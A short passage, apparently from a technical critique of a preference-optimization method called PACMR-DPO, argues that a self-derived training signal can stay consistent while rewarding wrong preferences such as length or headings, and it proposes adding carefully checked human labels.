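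A model that prefers headings for every prompt, or always picks the longer answer, is perfectly consistent under back-translation but can still be wrong. The theorem assumes an outer signal that reflects what people want, while PACMR-DPO's signal comes from the model itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to the method in practice. A few hundred carefully checked labels, including some from screen-reader users, would give the outer level information about the hot-pot pair that reworded prompts cannot provide.
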